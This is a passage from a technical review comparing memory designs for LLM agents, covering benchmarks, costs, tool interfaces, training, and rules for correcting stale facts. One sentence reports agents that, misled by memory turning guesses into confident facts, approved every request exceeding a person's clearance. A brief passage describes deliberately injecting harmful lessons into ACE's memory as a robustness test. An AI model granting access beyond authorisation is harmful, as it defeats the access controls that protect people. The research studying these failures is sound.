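Mem0 condenses a history in advance and answers questions faster than BM25. Averaged over a wider set of tasks and using GPT-4o mini, it took about 2.2 seconds per question, compared with 7.4 for BM25. But Mem0 took 4,108 seconds to build its memory, while BM25 needed less than one. At that rate, Mem0 would have to answer about 790 questions about the same history to make up the time. It was also less accurate, answering 27% of questions correctly compared with BM25's 56%.

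Many of these tasks reward exact word matches, which favors BM25. The gap narrows or reverses on harder kinds of question. The researchers also had to cap Letta's tool calls, because the local models sometimes issued hundreds of duplicates. Letta's accuracy figures therefore reflect how well a mid-sized model manages its own memory more than how well the design would work with a stronger model.

Slow writes to memory can also leave it out of date. In a simulation with sessions five seconds apart, Mem0, Letta and three other systems answered from a memory that was one or more sessions behind. Sessions that start a day apart would not have this problem, but several agents working on the same migration might.

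SOMEM's documents are expensive too. The full LoCoMo test cost $229.73 with SOMEM and $6.75 with Mem0. About half of SOMEM's cost went to building the memory. SOMEM answered 133 more questions correctly, at roughly $1.70 for each extra one. Discounts for text the provider has already processed would reduce its total to about $96. Each SOMEM answer took about 20 seconds and five to seven model calls.

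### What condensing loses and why the original matters

Condensing helps when an answer depends on several scattered pieces, because the system has already brought them together, and it can help when a fact changes. It loses individual details that seemed unimportant and, in some systems, most of what the assistant said. In one experiment by Wu, Wang and colleagues, reducing conversations to facts about the user lowered accuracy overall but raised it on questions that span several sessions.

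They also combined the two by keeping the original exchanges as the stored text and adding the extracted facts only to the index, so a search could match a short fact and return the passage it came from. This retrieved 9.4% more of the relevant passages and raised accuracy by 5.4%. For the migration, a search for "database port" would match the indexed fact and return the exchange in which the agent found the log line. An agent in a later session could then see where the port number came from, and that the password and the firewall had already been ruled out.

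Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory in the LLM Era*, reached a similar conclusion after reimplementing ten memory systems with the same models. They advise designers to keep the raw dialogue. On LongMemEval questions about what the assistant had said, with a 72-billion-parameter model, Mem0 scored an F1 of 47, compared with 75 for MemoryOS, which moves conversations through three tiers of storage.

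Some of their other evidence is less consistent. They attribute Mem0's advantage over its own graph version to the detail that graphs discard, but the graph version scored higher on LoCoMo with the smaller model. MemGPT and MemoryBank both archive raw messages and still did poorly, so keeping the original text is not enough without a good way to retrieve it.

Adler and Zehavi, who argue against extracting anything when saving, report that their own system scores 87.8% on LongMemEval and 76.6% on BEAM's million-token conversations, where the best earlier result they cite is 73.9%. These results show that a design centered on search can compete at that length, but they don't measure its advantage over extraction when both use the same model and judge.

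Privacy can be a good reason to delete the verbatim record, but disk space seldom is. Omri, Gan and colleagues estimate that a million tokens of history, with an index for search by meaning, takes about 7 megabytes per user. Keeping the record protects against mistakes in entries, documents and compaction summaries.

The case for keeping original records is probably stronger for agents that carry out tasks than for chatbots. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) tested eight memory systems on five kinds of task and found that they struggled with records of agents' actions. Formats fixed in advance dropped evidence about individual steps, such as which command the agent ran and what it returned. Even when the evidence was kept, a single automatic search often failed to find it. An ordinary agent harness that searched only once it had a question generalized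 best across the kinds of task, and giving it tools for searching its memory improved its LoCoMo score by 49.6%.

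## Memory tools and file tools compared directly

Yuan and colleagues varied both the search method and the form of storage, and the search method changed accuracy on LoCoMo far more. The tools an agent uses to save and find its memories might therefore matter a good deal, and the most direct test is to change only the tools.

Direct comparison is hard with existing products. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) point out in *HEAMS* that many memory systems are closely tied to their own harness. Letta, for example, exposes memory mainly through its own agents, so a researcher who swaps in Letta's memory also replaces much of the software around the model.

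### Letta's filesystem result and the dispute with Mem0

One early attempt is Letta's 2025 post *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory: Is a Filesystem All You Need?* Letta's researchers put LoCoMo's conversations into a file and attached it to an agent running GPT-4o mini, which answered 74.0% of the questions correctly. Mem0 had reported 68.5% for the best version of its own memory product, which stores facts in a graph, so the agent with a file seemed to have done better.

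The setup doesn't fully support that conclusion. The researchers had loaded the whole history in advance, so the agent never had to decide what to save. It also didn't have to suspect that there was something to look up, because a rule made it call the search tool first and keep searching until it chose to answer. Letta imposed this rule because GPT-4o mini is a fairly weak model. The test therefore skipped the two steps at which Saha's agents failed, saving information and deciding to look for it.

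Letta's agent also had more than a plain filesystem. Letta's platform automatically embeds attached files, so the agent could search them by meaning as well as by exact text. An agent with only a shell can't do that unless somebody builds an index for it. Mem0's *Your AI Agent's Memory Is Just a File. That's the Problem* lists the lack of semantic search as one objection to file memory. Letta's result doesn't rebut that objection, because the agent had semantic search.

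Letta also didn't rerun Mem0. The 68.5% came from Mem0's own experiment, and Mem0's score varies widely with who runs the test and which model they use. In *DeltaMem*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) got 57.9% for Mem0's basic version on LoCoMo, also with GPT-4o mini. Fu and colleagues got 80.3% with GPT-6 Luna. The newer model probably explains most of that 22-point difference, but when scores vary this much, a 5.5-point gap between Letta's and Mem0's separate experiments doesn't mean much.

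The post was partly a reply to Mem0, which had published LoCoMo scores for MemGPT, the system Letta's founders wrote. Letta said its researchers couldn't work out how anyone had loaded LoCoMo's conversations into MemGPT without substantially rewriting the code. It also said Mem0 hadn't responded to requests for an explanation or supplied a modified version. This is a good reason to distrust Mem0's figure for MemGPT, but Letta didn't provide a better one. It tested its recently added file attachment feature, not the memory hierarchy MemGPT was known for. Both companies also had a product to promote.

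Letta attributes the high score to the agent's ability to write its own queries and keep trying. For example, given the question "How does Calvin stay motivated when faced with setbacks?", it could search for "Calvin motivation setbacks". This advantage comes from repeated search, which a memory tool can offer as easily as a file tool. The post's conclusion is more modest than its subtitle. Letta writes that a well-designed agent with simple file tools can do well on retrieval benchmarks such as LoCoMo, and the experiment supports that.

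### The same instructions with two kinds of memory

A better-matched experiment favors the dedicated tools. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar grid games whose rules, controls and goals the agent must discover by playing. The score measures how efficiently the agent uses actions on each level compared with people.

Two groups of agents had the same 50-line skill, a short file of instructions that told them to write a program predicting the effect of each action and to revise it whenever a prediction failed. One of these groups kept what it learned in a memory subsystem with seven tools, for saving, recalling, searching, updating, forgetting and linking entries and for following references. The other used plain Markdown files. A third group had the memory subsystem and a simpler skill. Each group had 25 agents running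 GPT-5.5, one per game, with a limit of two hours.

| Skill | Memory | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive program | Subsystem with seven tools | 50.2% |
| Predictive program | Markdown files | 38.4% |
| Simpler baseline | Subsystem with seven tools | 41.7% |

The first two rows, which are 11.8 points apart, differ in more than their tools because the subsystem also had automatic parts. Before each turn, the harness selected memories related to recent events and put about four of them into the prompt. When the agent was idle or had finished a task, a separate process could merge near-duplicates, reconcile conflicting values and prune old entries. Replacing the subsystem with Markdown files removed all of this along with the seven tools. Furgale and colleagues also ran each condition only once, and changing the skill moved the score by 8.5 points, nearly as much as changing the memory.

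Still, the agents used the tools heavily. They saved 3,262 memories and read entries 27,115 times by calling a tool, more than twice the 12,654 times that the harness supplied one automatically. Saha's coding agents, by contrast, wrote at most one note per run. Two likely reasons for the difference are that the skill included instructions for the game-playing agents to maintain their memory from level to level, and that an agent discovering a game's rules can't look them up in the code.

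Agents that recalled more often per decision also completed more levels (a rank correlation of 0.52). Recall may have helped, or agents that got further may have had more worth recalling. Some of the writing was clearly wasted, since reflections made up 22% of the saved entries but only 1% of what the agents later read.

### How a change of tools reshapes the store

*Filesystem-Based Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) tested different tools on one kind of store, a directory of Markdown files. Each file starts with a short header that listings and searches display first. Headings divide the text below it, and each fact has a pointer to its source.

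Three agents have separate jobs around this directory. A management agent files and reorganizes new material. A search agent answers questions from the store and cites its sources. An execution agent carries out tasks, and the system turns the record of its work into reusable skills, which go into the same directory as the facts. Separate roles make it possible to use a strong model in one and a weak model in another, which a single agent doing everything doesn't allow.

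The experiments compared three kinds of memory store: a hierarchy that the management agent organized, a verbatim dump, and passages retrieved by search. They also varied the amount of incoming material, the search tools, and whether agents worked through a sandboxed shell or functions in the style of a memory tool. They tested the agents on questions about long conversations and on embodied tasks, in which an agent acts in an environment.

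Changing the set of tools altered the shape of the store as much as changing the model did. A developer who moves the migration agent from a shell to a memory tool should expect different notes, even with the same model and instructions. This may be because, as Paterson points out, one shell command can change many notes at once. The new notes won't necessarily be better, since no shape gave the best answers across all the tests.

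Organizing stored material reliably reduced the resources needed to search it, by roughly half when there was a lot of material. Organization by itself did not improve any agent's answers in the study.

Whether a cheaper search is worth the trouble depends on how often somebody searches. If it costs $K$ tokens to organize the store, and a search costs $r$ tokens without organization and $r/2$ with it, organizing pays for itself after

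$$n = \frac{2K}{r}$$

searches. With made-up values of 150,000 tokens for the organizing and 10,000 for an unorganized search, that is 30 searches. An agent migrating one database over ten sessions might not search its notes that often, though a team of agents sharing a store would get there quickly. (The formula ignores the cost of keeping the store in order afterwards.)

As the stores grew, all but the strongest management agent also filed information less consistently. This fits Anthropic's explanation that it chose ordinary files partly because newer models are better at organizing them. But the accumulated memory still helped every model the researchers measured, and early memories stayed useful, so an untidy store can evidently be worth keeping even if it takes more work to search.

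The best memory format depended on the agent using it. A verbatim log of earlier episodes worked best for a strong execution agent. With a weak one, the ranking reversed, and only the best curated store of skills remained effective. Verbatim logs, which did well in question-answering tests, may therefore be less useful by themselves to an agent that can't extract the lessons from a long log.

### Teaching a model to manage its memory

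Letta argues that agents use file tools well because they saw so many of them in training, especially training for coding. Anthropic gave a similar reason for replacing its memory functions with a directory. If this is right, the advantage comes from training rather than from files themselves, and practice with memory operations should make a model good at those too. Several experiments from 2026 tried training models this way.

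Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Memory*, gave two small Qwen models six tools. Three of them add, update and delete entries in a long-term store. The other three manage the prompt by retrieving entries, summarizing parts of the conversation and filtering out irrelevant messages. The researchers then trained the models by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to a high reward more likely. Each training episode had three stages:

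1. The agent encounters some information in casual conversation and may save it.
2. The harness clears the conversation, keeps the store, and sends the agent unrelated messages as distractions.
3. The agent gets a question that depends on the information from the first stage.

Because the conversation is gone by the third stage, the agent must rely on what it saved. The reward arrives only at the end, but training applies it to every earlier step, so a good decision to save something gets credit for a correct answer many steps later. The reward also includes separate scores for how well the agent managed its prompt and its store. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, the larger model scored 0.544 with the full reward and 0.509 with a reward for correct answers alone.

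The table gives average scores on five benchmarks, which include simulated household tasks and science experiments as well as questions.

| Model | No memory | Mem0 | Six tools, untrained | Six tools, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.05 | 37.14 | 33.43 | 41.96 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.97 | 44.70 | 45.59 | 54.31 |

Training added 8.5 points for one model and 8.7 for the other. Without training, the larger model did worse with the six tools than with Mem0, and on two of the five benchmarks it did worse than with no memory. Yu and colleagues trained the models only on HotpotQA, so the skill carried over to quite different tasks.

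Before training, the larger model saved 0.92 entries per HotpotQA episode and almost never updated one. After training, it saved 1.64 entries and made 0.13 updates per episode. It also retrieved entries slightly less often (1.95 times instead of 2.31) while answering more questions correctly. The main complaint about Hermes Agent is that some models never call the memory tool, and this result suggests that training can fix at least part of that problem.

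On HotpotQA, training a version with only the long-term memory tools added 6.3 points, and the tools for managing the prompt added another 2.4, so long-term memory doesn't account for the whole gain. Some of the improvement may also come from practice at answering questions, because the experiment has no model that received the same amount of training without memory tools.

Zhang and colleagues focused on how an agent writes to memory. Their agent reads each session, searches a store of one-sentence entries, and decides what to add or update. A separate model, GPT-4o mini, answers the questions and stays the same throughout, so any gain has to come from a better store. They generated dialogues for which they knew the ideal set of entries, and rewarded the agent for coming close to it. Earlier work rewarded the agent for correct answers, which they object to because the answering model makes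 its own mistakes and the questions never cover every entry.

The calculation leaves out entries that are identical in both stores and matches the remaining ones by meaning. Each matched pair gets a score $s$, the share of the ideal entry's keywords that appear in the agent's version. With $n_a$ unmatched or differing entries in the agent's store and $n_i$ in the ideal one, the main part of the reward is an $F_1$ score, calculated as for word overlap but with

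$$P = \frac{\sum s}{n_a}, \qquad R = \frac{\sum s}{n_i} $$

Suppose the ideal store has one new entry, "the database moved to port 6432", with the keywords "database" and "6432". The agent writes "the database has a new port" and, unnecessarily, "the user was in a hurry". The agent's first entry matches the ideal one but contains only one of the two keywords, so $s = 0.5$, $P = 0.25$, $R = 0.5$ and the reward is 0.33. Training on this reward encourages the agent to record the port number and leave out the unnecessary entry.

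Training raised the 8-billion-parameter version's LoCoMo score from 71.0 to 75.1. On HaluMem, a test of errors in memory systems, its score for extracting facts rose from 68.0 to 80.7. Its score for updating facts rose less, from 31.8 to 41.5, and remained below Zep's 47.3. Training a model to correct old entries seems to be harder than training it to write new ones.

*Agentic Memory* and *DeltaMem* trained models on entries. *From Passive Retrieval to Active Memory Navigation* (2026) trained a model to move between layers of memory with tool calls, from raw conversations through compact records and topic summaries to a user profile. The model averaged 62.7 on three memory benchmarks, compared with 48.4 for the same tools and store without training. A version whose tools reached only the compact records scored 44.9, so the trained model still needed the other layers.

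Researchers can train a model to organize files as well. Singh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Librarian Agents* that agents are good at navigating directories but have rarely been trained to build one for later use. Their builder agent receives documents, without the questions that will follow, and writes summary files that link back to the originals. It can create a file, merge several into a higher-level one, delete one of its own files, or stop. A second agent, which the researchers don't train, then answers questions by listing and reading files.

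Learning from the final answers alone would give the builder little idea of which edits had helped. *Organize then Retrieve* (2026) describes direct training of this kind as highly unstable and instead revises the written instructions of the agent that manages its files. Singh and colleagues have the answering agent try some questions after every eight turns and reward the builder for the change:

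$$r_k = S(F_k) - S(F_{k-1})$$

$S(F_k)$ is the share of questions answered correctly with the directory as it stood at test $k$. The differences in $S$ between consecutive tests add up to the total improvement, so the builder gains nothing from damaging the directory and then repairing it. There is also a reward for the final answers.

On 50 held-out tasks from BrowseComp-Plus, which tests research across many documents, the answering agent got 28% right with the untrained builder's files and 77% with the trained builder's. Part of this success may come from the test itself, because a set of documents that goes with a single question gives a builder some idea of what the question will be about. But when the researchers used 7 to 10 generated questions per set, the trained builder still led by 64% to 24%.

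The trained builder also helped with documents from other fields. On Stack Overflow questions, 85.5% of answers were right, against 11.5% for the best rival method. The gap was smaller in biology (34.5% against 19.5%) and smallest in competition mathematics (36.0% against 33.0%).

This appears to conflict with the finding in *Filesystem-Based Memory for LLM Agents* that organization made search more efficient but did not improve answers. Training may be the difference, since Singh and colleagues rewarded their builder for correct answers. The answering agent read about 27 files and 9,300 tokens per question with the trained builder's files, compared with fewer than 3 files and 1,200 tokens with the untrained builder's. But at ten questions per set, the trained version used about a third fewer tokens per correct answer, including the tokens used to build the files. The documents were also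 static, whereas an agent's notes may need updating, for example when its database moves to another port.

The training results weaken the familiarity argument without refuting it. Training made small models much better at operations they had used badly, both with entries and with files. Singh and colleagues' builder learned to work on files through four purpose-built actions rather than general shell commands, so a model can use file storage without familiar tools. But a developer who rents a model from Anthropic or OpenAI usually can't train it like this and has to work with whatever tools the provider trained it on, so familiarity remains a good reason for that developer to prefer files.

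### The missing comparison

None of these experiments changes only the tools while keeping the trained agent and its stored information the same. Letta compared two separate experiments, the NVIDIA team changed the automatic loading and the upkeep along with the tools, and the researchers who trained models didn't train an equivalent one on the other interface. Letta also runs a leaderboard, but it compares models with the tools held constant.

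A cleaner experiment would cross the form of storage with the tools:

| | Dedicated memory functions | General file tools |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded entries | As in Letta's original blocks | One small file per entry, with the size limit enforced when the agent saves |
| Free-form notes | As in Claude's memory tool | As in Anthropic's hosted service |

The comparison would also need a group with no memory. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the model, prompt, token budget and scoring the same in every group, and restricting the main comparison to tasks for which the memory contained something relevant. Without that restriction, the result depends on how often the memory was useful. Semantic search would have to be available to every group or to none.

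Some of the software for this comparison exists. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) rebuilds several families of memory design behind one interface, because a commercial product's score reflects both its basic design and private tuning. Goel and colleagues let a researcher separately change the memory system, the agent, or the rule for when the harness calls memory. In their framework, the model can call memory as a tool, or the harness can recall related memories before each turn and store the exchange afterwards. But every memory system has to fit four operations (retain, recall, delete and consolidate), which they acknowledge leaves out features such as directly editable blocks in the prompt. This restriction would also leave out most of what an agent can do to a folder with a shell. Their benchmarks are conversations without complex tool use.

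The tasks would have to span sessions. In one of them, the agent might find the new port in a log during session 2 and be unable to open that log in session 3. The researchers would record whether the agent saved the number, found it again and used it. Detecting the difference between success rates of 75% and 70%, with the conventional 80% probability, would take about 1,250 runs per group, or 6,250 for all five groups. Running the same tasks in every group would reduce that number somewhat. Xu and colleagues did 8,000 runs in their study of coding agents, so a study of this size is feasible.

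Even then, the answer would apply only to models that had seen far more shell commands than memory functions in training. To separate the effect of the tools' design from the effect of practice with them, the researchers would have to train one copy of a small open model on each interface, with the same number of steps and the same reward, and repeat the comparison.

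## Keeping a growing memory correct

An agent that keeps a memory for ten sessions has to correct it as well as add to it. A stored database location can go out of date, a recorded guess can turn out to be wrong, and a rewrite can drop a detail that a later session needs. These problems affect both structured entries and free-form notes, so a designer also has to choose a rule for how new information changes what is already stored.

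### How a store goes wrong

An outdated fact does more harm than an irrelevant one. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) asked models 74 questions with the current fact in the prompt, alongside either an unrelated memory or an older version of the same fact. Qwen2.5 answered all 74 correctly with the unrelated memory but only 33 with the older version, even though the prompt explained the order of the two versions. Qwen3 dropped from 74 to 65. Every new mistake repeated the outdated fact.

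The test may overstate the problem. In one example, the "newer" fact is that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro* and the older one names the real author, Beaumarchais, so the models' training favored the outdated answer. The same bias can occur in real work, though. Port 5432 is the default for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, so a model given both ports may favor the wrong one.

Correcting a fact can leave conclusions drawn from it in memory. If an agent writes "open port 5432 in the firewall" in session 1 and corrects only the port entry in session 2, the firewall note will still mislead it in session 3. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) measured this effect with 462 questions asked after a correction. Accuracy was 90.7% when the outdated conclusion stayed in memory and 99.6% when the researchers removed it. Replacing it with an unrelated statement of the same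 length gave 99.1%, so the lower accuracy came from the conclusion's content, not its length. The longer an error went unnoticed, the more conclusions depended on it, and the less it helped to fix only the original fact.

Some contradictions are implicit. For example, a note that the company has shut down the old database server makes the server's port number useless, even though the note doesn't mention the port. AAIF describes a benchmark, STALE, for such cases. The strongest model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2%.

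Duplicates make it more likely that an outdated value will remain in memory after an update. Removing them can also cause errors, because contradictory entries can be almost identical, such as "the database uses port 5432" and "the database uses port 6432". AAIF reports that in MemClaw, a shared memory service, duplicate detection could reject a contradictory entry before the software had a chance to replace the old one, so the correction would never be stored.

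Guesses can also end up stored as facts. According to OpenTrain's summary of the paper *Manufactured Confidence*, memory products such as Mem0 and LangMem turned casual, hedged remarks into confident, dated assertions. Agents in the paper's constructed tests then treated these assertions as verified and approved every request that exceeded a person's clearance. In the migration, "maybe the password expired" could become "the database password expired in session 2".

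Agents also save their own mistaken beliefs to memory. In *Is this machine playing?*, some agents with 30 hours of experience did worse than agents with none. One had written that it must build towers by throwing instead of placing. When the researchers deleted that belief from a copy of its memory, the copy built a taller tower. Because they chose this agent for the test, the result shows that a false note can hold an agent back, but not how often this happens.

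### Four update rules

Suppose the store holds port 5432 and the agent learns that the port is now 6432.

| Rule | What the store holds afterwards | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Append | Both values | A later session finds the old value, alone or beside the new one |
| Last write wins | The latest value saved under a key such as "database, port" | A mistaken or late write replaces a correct value |
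| Replace by name | The entry `database-port`, with whatever the agent wrote | The agent creates `connection` instead and leaves the old entry alone |
| Retire the old entry | 6432 as the active value, and 5432 marked as replaced and linked to it | The software doesn't recognize that both concern the same thing, or a search returns retired entries too |

Last-write-wins and replace-by-name leave the same text when all goes well. Software matches the keys in last-write-wins, while the agent picks the entry in replace-by-name.

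Both erase the old value, so the memory can't recover if session 4 reads an old script and saves 5432 again. *MoM* (2026) objects to overwriting for this reason, and also to leaving replaced records active. It recommends keeping replaced records only as evidence of where the current value came from.

To retire an entry, software must detect that a newer fact conflicts with it. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes software that turns a clear statement into a subject, a relation and an object, such as (database, port, 6432). If an active fact has the same subject and relation but a different object, the software marks the old fact as no longer valid and links it to the new one, without calling a model. For looser prose, such as "the orders table times out unless copied in batches", it uses a similarity check and a model's judgment.

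Storing a fact under the wrong key can cause it to be lost, even when the overwrite rule works as designed. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), a system stored a permanent allergy in a slot for the user's state of health, and an entry about a passing cold replaced it. An agent that stored a database's port under "database status" could lose the port in the same way the next time it recorded an outage.

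### When facts reverse

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when stored advice becomes wrong without notice. Each run had 160 tasks in four phases of 40. In the first phase, one tool worked for a given kind of task. Conditions changed slightly in the second phase. In the third they fully reversed, so that a different tool was correct although the tasks looked the same. The old conditions returned in the fourth. The researchers repeated this with 50 random streams, once with simulated tools and once with programs that read real files.

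Their own mechanism, TEPA, stores each observation as a value under a key and counts the times it later succeeded ($s$) and failed ($f$). From these it estimates how likely the entry is to be valid:

$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

TEPA retires an entry if $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five outcomes, or if its recent success rate falls below 0.34 after at least three. The second condition lets TEPA retire a failing entry sooner. An entry with 20 successes would have to fail 49 times before $q$ dropped below 0.3, but one success in its last three outcomes puts its recent success rate below 0.34. A retired entry stays in an archive, and later evidence can restore it.

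| Test | Append | Last write wins | No memory | Retire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools, reversal phase | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.309 | 0.950 |
| Real file tools, reversal phase | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.298 | 0.950 |
| User preferences, reversal phase | 0.138 | – | 0.837 | 0.872 |
| Facts stated outright | 0.583 | 0.890 | – | 0.890 |

With both kinds of tools, an agent that kept its old advice did worse than one with no memory. TEPA's success rate of 0.950 means about two failures in 40 tasks, roughly the number the rule needs to detect the change. With retirement switched off, success in the simulated reversal fell to 0.211.

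Last write wins did badly with tools because the test defined it to save only successful outcomes. The old advice therefore stayed in place until the agent happened to succeed with something else. A version that also recorded failures could have dropped the advice sooner. In the last row, where a stream of text states each new fact directly and a language model answers the questions, last write wins tied with retirement.

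The port example falls between these cases. Session 2 fails on 5432 and then succeeds on 6432, so a last-write-wins rule would store the right value. But if session 2 had ended before the agent found the new port, and the memory recorded only successes, session 3 would try 5432 again.

The first three rows involve no language model. The researchers used fixed programs to isolate the effect of the rules, so these scores don't show how often a model would follow an outdated entry. A condition they derive helps to connect the two. If a search exposes the old value with probability $\xi$, the agent follows it with probability $\eta$, and current memories otherwise add a benefit $b$, memory becomes worse than none when

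$$\xi\eta > b$$

In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, the old fact was always in view, so $\xi = 1$. The value of $\eta$ was 0.55 (41/74) for Qwen2.5 and 0.12 (9/74) for Qwen3. A better model reduces the harm considerably, but even at $\eta = 0.12$, an agent that often consults a stale store will sometimes go wrong.

Retirement has limits too. Its score on preferences over all four phases was within 0.2 points of the agent with no memory, so it mainly undid harm that memory had caused. It also depends on good keys. Corrupting 5% of the keys lowered success in the simulated reversal to 0.908, and corrupting 20% lowered it to 0.777. On questions that require chaining several facts, TEPA answered 4% correctly and append-only memory 8%. With a stream of facts about 262,000 tokens long, TEPA scored 0% and append-only memory 35%, though these tests used no more than 100 questions each.

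### Keeping retired entries out of sight

Much of the benefit of retiring an entry disappears if the agent sees that entry again. The best systems in *Ground Truth First* kept the old record but linked it to its replacement, which mentioned the earlier value in its own text, as in "port 6432, formerly 5432". One of these systems answered 120 of 123 questions about updated facts correctly, including all 42 about current values. Displaying the retired records showed the answering model outdated values again.

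*StaleBench* (2026) found a library in use whose default search returned retired facts beside valid ones and broke ties between versions by the order in which they had been stored, so the current version didn't come first. The study also tested whether two releases of another memory system retired outdated memories. It answered each question from the oldest surviving memory about the subject, which is correct only if the system has already removed or merged the outdated ones. The older release scored 0.353, and 0.140 in a harder version of the test. The newer one scored 0.007, about the same as a system that stores everything.

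According to *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), a memory's link to its source record stays correct even after a newer record replaces that source. The link alone therefore doesn't keep the memory correct. The migration agent's note about port 5432, for example, could cite session 1 accurately and still be wrong.

### Twelve systems and changing knowledge

*Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve memory systems with two simpler baselines. One test used LongMemEval questions about facts that changed, and counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer word for word. The times below are averages per question and include a share of the time needed to build the memory.

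| System | How it handles new information | Correct on changed facts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zep | Marks old facts invalid, with dates | 44.4% | 155.1 s |
| Cognee | Keeps dated versions in a graph | 37.8% | 116.5 s |
| MemoryOS | Removes the least used material when full | 35.6% | 28.6 s |
| MemTree | Updates summaries along one branch of a tree | 31.1% | 15.9 s |
| Whole history in the prompt | Keeps everything | 20.0% | – |
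| Mem0 | A model adds, rewrites or deletes facts | 15.6% | 35.9 s |
| LightMem | Appends dated facts | 15.6% | 3.7 s |

Zep's lead is consistent with the argument for retiring entries, and Zhou, Li and colleagues credit systems that link a later fact to the same person or thing as the earlier one. But the systems differ in much besides their update rules. Every score is also a multiple of 1/45, which suggests the test had only 45 questions, of which Zep would have answered 20 correctly and Mem0 seven.

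Other tests produce different rankings. Fu and colleagues got 91% for Mem0 on LongMemEval's questions about changed facts, using a newer model and having a model judge the answers. *Ground Truth First* cites another benchmark on which Mem0 scored 18% and Zep 7%. Retiring outdated facts in the database therefore doesn't guarantee good answers, and search and wording matter too.

The most accurate systems were also the slowest. Zhou, Li and colleagues attribute the difference in speed to how much of the memory each new fact changes. MemTree and LightMem change a small part, while systems that keep reorganizing a whole graph or several databases slow down as the memory grows. Changing a single entry is fast for the same reason.

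In another experiment, making MemoryOS stricter about which memories it merged barely changed its LoCoMo score, which rose from 23.2 to 23.5. Making it wait longer before saving memories lowered the score to 20.6.

### Changing one entry or rewriting the whole text

A store can also lose correct information when a model condenses it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this context collapse in *Agentic Context Engineering*. They observed it on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, while testing Dynamic Cheatsheet, which keeps a memory of useful strategies and has a model rewrite all of it after each task. At step 60, the memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the memory to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any memory.

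ACE keeps the memory as a list of short items called a playbook. Each item has an identifier and counts of how often it proved helpful or harmful. One model call attempts the task, another draws lessons from the attempt, and a third writes a few new or changed items. Ordinary code then merges these into the list, so the model never rewrites the rest. A separate step removes items that mean nearly the same thing as another item.

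On AppWorld, the average of the two success measures was 53.3 without a playbook, 56.9 when the model rewrote the playbook each time, and 70.3 when ACE made these small updates to single items. The small updates therefore account for 13.4 of the 17 points gained. On FiNER, a financial labeling test, ACE cost $2.90 compared with $17.70 for Dynamic Cheatsheet, mostly because ACE didn't keep regenerating old text.

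The collapse is one recorded case, and the comparison covers one benchmark and one model, DeepSeek-V3.1. ACE as a whole also helped three other models, though it helped Llama 3.3 much less. Its entries hold strategies, which rarely change suddenly as a port number can, so the experiment tests the preservation of detail more than the correction of facts.

ACE's scores also depended on feedback. When the researchers deliberately gave it harmful lessons at every fifth step, it still scored 76.1% on FiNER, compared with 70.7% for the model alone, but with harmful lessons at every step it scored 66.7%. It scored 67.3% when it learned during the test without correct answers to check against, so unintentional errors can also make a memory worse than none.

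Later results are mixed. *SpecForge* (2026) used ACE to maintain descriptions of how pieces of code behave. The playbook grew item by item, but each round a model rewrote all the descriptions from it. One rewrite introduced errors into descriptions that had been correct, the score fell from 0.670 to 0.604, and ACE spent the next two rounds recovering. Itemized memory evidently doesn't protect work that the agent keeps regenerating from it. *DeepEdu-F* (2026), which builds on ACE, notes that ACE doesn't settle how to produce good edits or which items to show as the playbook grows. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) let agents develop their own methods for managing context and reports better results than earlier methods with fewer tokens, using 1,500 to 86,000 depending on the task.

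These points also apply to free-form notes. An agent can replace one line in a notes file without changing the rest, whereas rewriting a whole Letta block risks losing any of the information in it. The ACE result supports small edits in either format. If a system rewrites its whole memory, as Anthropic's dreaming does, keeping the old store lets it recover from a collapse.

### What size limits do

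A size limit on a field keeps an entry from growing forever by forcing the agent to condense it, but each condensation may lose details. If a detail survives each condensation with probability $p$, independently, it survives $k$ of them with probability $p^k$. With a made-up $p$ of 0.95, that is 60% after ten condensations. If the agent cuts the same proportion each time, a field twice as large needs condensing about half as often, which raises the chance of survival to 77% after the same amount of writing.

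Giving each entry its own size limit contains the damage when the agent condenses one. If it shortens an entry about row counts, a port number stored in another entry is unaffected. With a single limit on the whole file, the agent may have to shorten an unrelated note to make room.

Experiments that vary the limit mostly find little effect when there is plenty of room. Zhang and colleagues set the size at which ACE starts merging and pruning to 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and got 78.6%, 78.4% and 78.3% on FiNER. A larger budget made no significant difference in *Forgetful but Faithful* either. *Total Cost of Agency* (2026) cut the number of memories a search could return from 32 to 2. Accuracy fell from 0.600 to 0.570, within the variation between runs, but the smaller setting eventually dropped an entry that a later step needed.

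A memory's size limit matters more when it is tight. *CarryOn* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) gave an agent a small memory with five fields, for finished work, remaining work, the next step, the kind of answer required and the programming interfaces it had already inspected. Success was higher with a limit of 128 tokens than with 64 or 256, and the software had to cut the text short more often at 64. The memory could be this small because exact values, such as account numbers, stayed in the original tool results, and a separate program selected from them what the agent would need next. The memory lasted for only one task.

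When memories don't all fit in the token budget, *FlexA-Mem* (2026) shows each one as raw text, an excerpt or a short record, depending on the space left. Adding this method to A-Mem raised its accuracy by 13.4% with a budget of 4,000 tokens and by 5.7% with 8,000, so how memories are shortened matters more when the budget is smaller.

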